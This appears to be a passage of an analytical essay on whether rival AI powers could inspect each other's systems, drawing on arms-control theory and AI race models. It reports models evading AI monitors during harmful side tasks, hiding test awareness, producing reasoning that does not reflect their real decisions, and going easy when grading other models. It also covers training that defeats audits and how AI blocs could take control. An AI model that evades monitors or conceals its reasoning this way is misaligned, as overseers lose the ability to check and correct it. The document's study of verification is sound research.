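In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to complete a harmful side task without alerting another AI that monitored them. Mythos 5.1 succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and 16–17% when it could. Reading the reasoning helped only modestly because the model hardly needed it, and did almost as well when Anthropic turned reasoning off. Mythos 5.1 was also better than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview at following instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. In all these tests, researchers told the models what to do or hide, so the results measure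 the models' ability to evade monitoring rather than their inclination to do so.

A model that never mentions being in a test may still know that it is in one, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in 10 of 16 sets of tests, activations showed this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned it in writing. A model can also write out its reasoning after it has made a decision. In some transcripts, Mythos 5.1 weighed at length whether to do something harmful, although its activations suggested that it had already decided to.

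### Proofs about small networks

A mathematical proof could cover every situation at once. For example, if a one-neuron network receives a request x between 0 and 40 and pays out max(0, 2x − 10), B can prove, without testing any requests, that the network never pays out more than 70.

Larger networks are harder to check because each neuron of this kind can be either on or off. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, although a good solver can rule out most of them in groups. In 2017 a team at Stanford University proved safety properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. These networks were of this size and had a handful of numerical inputs, such as distance and speed. A's agent, by contrast, reads text and has billions of weights. Before trying to prove anything about it, B would have to define "an attack on the grid" as a precise condition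 on its outputs.

Inspection also has a limit in principle, because under standard cryptographic assumptions someone who trains a network can sometimes hide a behaviour in it that no practical inspection will find.

### When the inspector is an advanced AI

An AI inspector could run far more tests than a human team and read the results faster. It could also build its own translation tool from the other side's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training such a tool for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. That is cheap for an AI power, though training one for a leading model would cost much more.

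A better inspector would probably also get more out of existing tools. Many of the failures in *AuditBench* were mistakes by the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a basic text-completion tool, it never used the tool. In another case, summaries of test conversations explicitly described a model's growing enthusiasm, and the investigator mistook it for flattery. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so these results understate what the best inspectors could now do.

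An AI inspector may be biased. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that another Claude model was responsible. A bias this small would rarely change a verdict, but it gives B a reason not to rely on an inspector related to A's agent.

### When one side is more capable

If A's agent is much more capable than B's inspector, the agent may notice flaws in a test that looks realistic to B. Models have steadily improved at recognising tests from one generation to the next, which suggests this could happen.

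A weaker inspector can still catch some sabotage. In a second set of Anthropic's sabotage tests, the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than Mythos 5.1. In the setting where Mythos 5.1 was stealthiest, it completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts and did so unnoticed in about 22%, so the monitor caught more than half of the completed sabotage. The monitor saw the full record of what Mythos 5.1 did, an advantage that B might lack.

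If A is much more capable than B, inspection can become one-sided, so that B can make believable promises but can't check A's. Proofs may help because checking one takes much less ability than finding it. A could prove something about its own agent, and B could check the proof with a simple program. For now, this would work only for agents small enough to prove things about.

### Systems designed to be read

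Developers could train networks that are easier to read instead of building better tools to read existing ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes this for translated activations. Other options include networks with fewer active connections or more separate parts. Some researchers argue that such networks need not be less capable, because many models can fit the same data equally well and a few of them are likely to be simple. Leskelä doubts that this argument extends to general intelligence, particularly when developers are competing and need their systems to be efficient.

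Training for readability is also risky, because if A knows which tool B will use, A can train its agent until the tool gives reassuring results, whether or not the agent has become safer. *AuditBench* shows how easily this could happen, since training that penalised confessions made models harder to audit without removing the behaviour. B would therefore want to keep some of its methods secret or take part in the training.

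### What the evidence is good enough for

The *AuditBench* results give a rough idea of which deals current methods could support. Suppose B thinks there is a 25% chance that A's agent is treacherous. B would gain 20 from a trade if the agent is honest and lose 80 if not, so it should accept only if the chance of treachery is below 20%. B would also gain 20 from disarming but lose 100,000 if A attacks, so it should disarm only if the chance is below about 0.02%.

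If an agent has a 25% chance of being treacherous before inspection, and the inspection catches a treacherous agent with probability d and never accuses an honest one, the chance of treachery after a clean result is 0.25(1 − d) / (0.25(1 − d) + 0.75).

| Treacherous agents that inspection catches | Chance of treachery after a clean result | Trade? | Disarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | No | No |
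| 22% | 20.6% | No | No |
| 58% | 12.3% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 3.2% | Yes | No |
| 99% | 0.33% | Yes | No |
| 99.99% | 0.003% | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows use the success rates from *AuditBench* for the hardest models and for the best tool. Present methods could therefore make some trades worthwhile, but they fall far short of what disarmament needs. Even this assessment is generous to the inspector, because the investigator in *AuditBench* always submitted ten guesses, so the study does not show how often it would have accused an honest model.

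Developers face similar uncertainty about their own systems. Anthropic has complete access to Mythos 5.1 and its training data, but in September 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

Repeating an imperfect inspection may not be enough for B to reach the standard for disarmament, because inspections that use similar tools are likely to miss the same agents. If each inspection caught 58% of treacherous agents independently of the others, nine clean results would meet the standard. But an agent trained to deceive one inspection may well deceive all nine.

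## Whether a world of several AI powers would be more stable

An inspection describes one agent at one moment, but AI powers will keep changing, and there may be more than two of them. In a multipolar world, where no power can dominate the rest, stability can mean that the powers do not fight, or that they stay independent instead of coming under the rule of one system or bloc. Neither guarantees the other. European states fought for centuries and remained separate, while an empire may be peaceful only because it has absorbed its rivals. Mutual inspection could prevent wars by letting powers make binding commitments, but the same ability to commit could help some of them combine against the rest.

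### Promises that successors must keep

In an earlier example, a rising power avoided an attack by running a program that would share a later prize. This worked only because the power could not replace the program. An AI system that keeps improving routinely replaces itself, so next year's version may contain none of the code its rival read.

Suppose each new version of B has a 99% chance of keeping a promise that the previous version kept. The promise then lasts much longer if B changes slowly:

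| How often B replaces itself | Versions in five years | Chance that the promise survives |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 5 | 95% |
| Once a month | 60 | 55% |
| Once a week | 260 | 7% |

An agreement with B therefore has to cover how B may change as well as what it may do. It would need rules on at least four matters:

- What counts as a new version. Retraining clearly does, but an edit to the harness, a change to long-term memory or a new agent that B creates could matter as much.
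- Which parts no version may alter, such as the code that enforces the promise.
- Who examines a successor, and for how long. Until the successor passes, the old version would stay in charge of everything the agreement covers.
- What B may do in an emergency. If B may repair a security flaw at once, it can slip other changes in with the repair. If it has to wait, a rival that knows about the flaw can exploit it.

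These rules would let A slow B's progress by asking for more time to read an upgrade. A deadline would prevent that, but it would favour successors too complicated for A to finish reading. The two powers could also put the promise outside both systems, in a jointly guarded machine that controls the shared funds or weapons whichever version of each system is running. This would avoid the problem of inheritance, but only for things the machine can hold.

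How often A must inspect B depends on how fast B could pull ahead. Suppose the two start equally strong, and either would attack once it was 50% stronger than the other. If B secretly breaks the agreement and gains 5% on A each month, it reaches that point in a little over eight months. If A needs one month to study what it finds and three to respond, inspecting every four months is enough. But if B gains 5% a week, it reaches that point in about eight weeks, and no inspection schedule would be enough because study and response alone take twice that long. AI inspectors could shorten the study, but they could do less to shorten the time it takes to move hardware or build defences. An agreement between fast-growing powers would therefore probably have to limit the speed of growth too.

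### Why states so rarely limit their arms

Human states have had little success with agreements of this kind. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) begins with a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should prefer a deal that gives them the same balance of power for less money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail to make one, because a state could let inspectors look anywhere.

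Their explanation is that a deal has to meet two competing requirements. Inspection must be thorough enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack.

Suppose B promises A not to build a weapon. For illustration, say that keeping the promise is worth 20 to B, building the weapon undetected is worth 60, and B gets 0 if A catches it. B will keep the promise only if inspections catch cheating at least two-thirds of the time. The deal is worth 15 to A, but A also learns about B's defences from inspections, so an attack is worth 3 to A for every 10 percentage points of detection. A will therefore keep the deal only if the detection rate is 50% or lower, and no level of inspection satisfies both. If a less revealing method halved what A learned at each detection rate, both would keep the deal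 at any rate from two-thirds upwards.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing the inspecting state could exploit militarily, an arms control deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They also show that a state needs closer monitoring if it can arm quickly or if the new weapon would be decisive. AI powers might meet both conditions. They point out that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods.

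Iraq in the 1990s is one example. The country had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm this, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

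Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to establish because the war had several possible causes, but their account explains why a government with no weapons behaved as if it had some.

### Whether software could escape the trade-off

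American and Soviet negotiators faced the same difficulty in the 1980s over intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides later reached a treaty, partly by agreeing to a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

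Software could take this idea further. An inspecting program inside a sealed box like those described earlier could read all of B's agent and report only "pass" or "fail". If the program were simple enough, both powers could read it beforehand, which would make it harder to infiltrate than a team of people.

If A can choose the questions, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one possibility out of about a million, such as the lowest offer B would accept. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance, and they would have to trust the box with everything it read.

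This escape from the trade-off works only for an agent that B admits to having. To look for hidden agents, inspectors would have to enter data centres and trace chips, and at a military site they would also learn much that is unrelated to their search. AI powers would then face the same trade-off as states.

Political will may also matter more than inspection methods. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be open in principle to a deal, and that they do not seem to be now. An AI power that expected to overtake its rivals soon might be equally uninterested in a deal.

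### Racing against a visible rival

Inspection could also make powers more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

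Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it loses, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e measures how much worse it considers losing than winning. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the other team gains nothing by trying to win. A small lead therefore forces the leader to take large risks.

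In this model, seeing a rival's ability raises the risk of disaster in close races and lowers it in unequal ones. For example, when µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader with ability 1.6 that cannot see its rival does best with a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If it can see that the rival's ability is 1.5, it cuts safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If it sees that the rival's ability is only 0.4, it can choose complete safety and still win.

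For two teams, the model's formulas give the following average risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of ability (µ) | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that can see only its own ability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. If it can also see its rivals' abilities, it cuts corners whenever the nearest rival is close in ability, even when both are strong. Seeing rivals therefore makes the race more dangerous in most of these cases. The fourth row is an exception. Enmity there is moderate and ability varies little, so seeing rivals makes the race safer.

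In that model the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a parameter m to measure how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. In the paper's main example, seeing the rival's ability makes the race more dangerous only when m is above 6. Below that, a close competitor gains too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, while a state that is far behind can see that it has lost and stop taking risks.

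Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In the space race the gap was small and public, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. Both examples fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and did not measure the risk of disaster in either.

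They also find that races are more dangerous when enmity is greater and when the loser can cause a disaster too. In the latter situation, each side benefits less from its own caution and so invests less in it. That is probably the case for AI, since a developer that loses the race does not stop running its systems.

Rivals cannot bind themselves in either model, even when they can see each other's ability. Suppose abilities are visible, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 and its rival 0.1. If each could read a binding promise of complete safety in the other's program, the leader would get 1 and the rival 0.5. At maximum enmity, the rival gets 0 with or without the promises, so it would have no reason to make one unless the leader also shared the prize.

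It matters which inspection methods mature first. Measuring what a system can do is easier than establishing what it will do, so AI powers may learn how close their race is before they can make credible promises to run it safely. Until then, a more limited exchange might help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race. When the rewards of winning are high, such a pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

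### Blocs and newcomers

Every additional power makes agreement harder. Three powers need six inspections, because each must inspect the other two, and ten powers need 90. If all ten release a new version every month, they need 1,080 inspections a year. The growing number of powers already makes nuclear diplomacy harder. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the old treaty-based approach as unlikely to work now that China is becoming a third nuclear peer.

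Adding competitors can also increase risk-taking. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67% when µ is 2, enmity is at its maximum and every team can see the others' ability. Adding teams reduces the risk only if each team knows just its own ability and ability varies widely, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

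Some AI powers will find it easier to inspect each other than to inspect the rest, for instance because they run versions of the same model. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect open societies to reach arms control agreements more easily with each other than with closed ones. AI powers might therefore form blocs with those they can inspect, even where their interests differ.

Suppose five AI powers have 20 units of computing power each, and three of them can inspect one another. Those three can bind themselves to act together, so each of the other two faces a bloc with 60 units. If the two outsiders cannot trust each other, the bloc can deal with them one at a time. Outsiders that expect to lose may surrender, which would leave the bloc in control without a war. They might still unite out of fear, as states have often done without being able to inspect each other. If all five could inspect one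 another equally well, any of them could join an alliance against a power that grew too strong. Uneven inspection is therefore probably a greater threat to their independence than inspection open to everyone.

The theory of commitments offers little guidance on blocs. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers any number of players, but it protects an agreement only against a player that breaks it alone. Suppose three powers agree to take 30 units each, and the other two would punish a lone cheat by leaving it with 10, so no power gains by cheating alone. The theorem does not rule out two of them switching programs together, seizing everything and dividing the 80 units that survive the fighting, for 40 each.

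It also assumes that every player can read every other player's device, which fails if the players form blocs. It assumes that the players are known from the start, which fails if newcomers arrive, and that each submits its device once, which fails if systems keep rewriting themselves. Two-player results about mutual reading may not carry over to such a world.

A newcomer with an unfamiliar design may be in danger just because nobody can inspect it. Suppose the existing powers would lose 10 by shutting it down now, but 100 if they let it grow and it turned hostile. They will shut it down if they think the chance of hostility is above 10%. If 15% of the newcomers they can't inspect are hostile, they will shut down all of them, including the 85% that are harmless. A newcomer that expects this has a reason to hide until it is strong enough to defend itself, and such hiding makes it more reasonable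 to fear newcomers.

Newcomers could avoid the danger by copying a design that the existing powers can read. This would keep the peace, but it would also let those powers decide what kinds of system may exist, and a flaw in the design would affect every system that shared it at once. The existing powers could also admit newcomers gradually. If a newcomer accepted a limit on its computing power, so that it could do at most 40 in damage, the existing powers would attack only if they put the chance of hostility above 25%. They would then leave the newcomers in this example alone while they learned to read them.

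### A proposal to open all AI research

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, sets out a plan that would make rivals far more visible to each other, though the rivals are states and developers rather than AI systems that read one another. The project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives only in 2040. Nearly all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal fails.

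Under what the plan calls total research transparency, outsiders could see the code and experiments behind each new model and buy computing time to run their own experiments. Model weights and some training data would stay secret inside guarded data centres. The plan therefore shares what rivals need to check each other's research but withholds what they could steal and run. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the plan would also prohibit rapid bursts of progress in which AI systems automate AI research. This prohibition addresses the problem of inspecting fast-growing powers.

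In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) supports open research, drawing on experience evaluating AI companies at METR. Evaluators there had to justify each question in advance, so they could ask about dangers they already suspected but had little chance of discovering others. Open research would let them look without having to ask. Cotra concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying safety commitments is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control.

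Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, has made some of the sharpest objections. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes them and replies. Krier fears that equipment for monitoring data centres and powers to shut down training would help governments to repress people, and that the plan has few safeguards against this. The plan's defenders answer that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that publishing the same information would spread power more widely. Krier also doubts that China would agree. They reply that China would otherwise fall further behind, and so has good reason to. That is a prediction about Chinese leaders, and nobody has tested it, although AI was a subject of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

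Plan A would also bring many competitors close together and let all of them see how close they are. The race models predict the most corner-cutting under these conditions if small leads are decisive. To prevent it, the plan relies on regulators banning the most dangerous practices, and on companies gaining little by rushing to a discovery that their rivals could read at once. Krier points out that better algorithms have become relatively less important to progress as the growth of computing power has sped up. If so, publishing the algorithms might not remove the advantage of being ahead. And if the agreement collapsed after several years, the competitors would be more evenly matched than before, and each would again have a reason to keep its next discovery secret.
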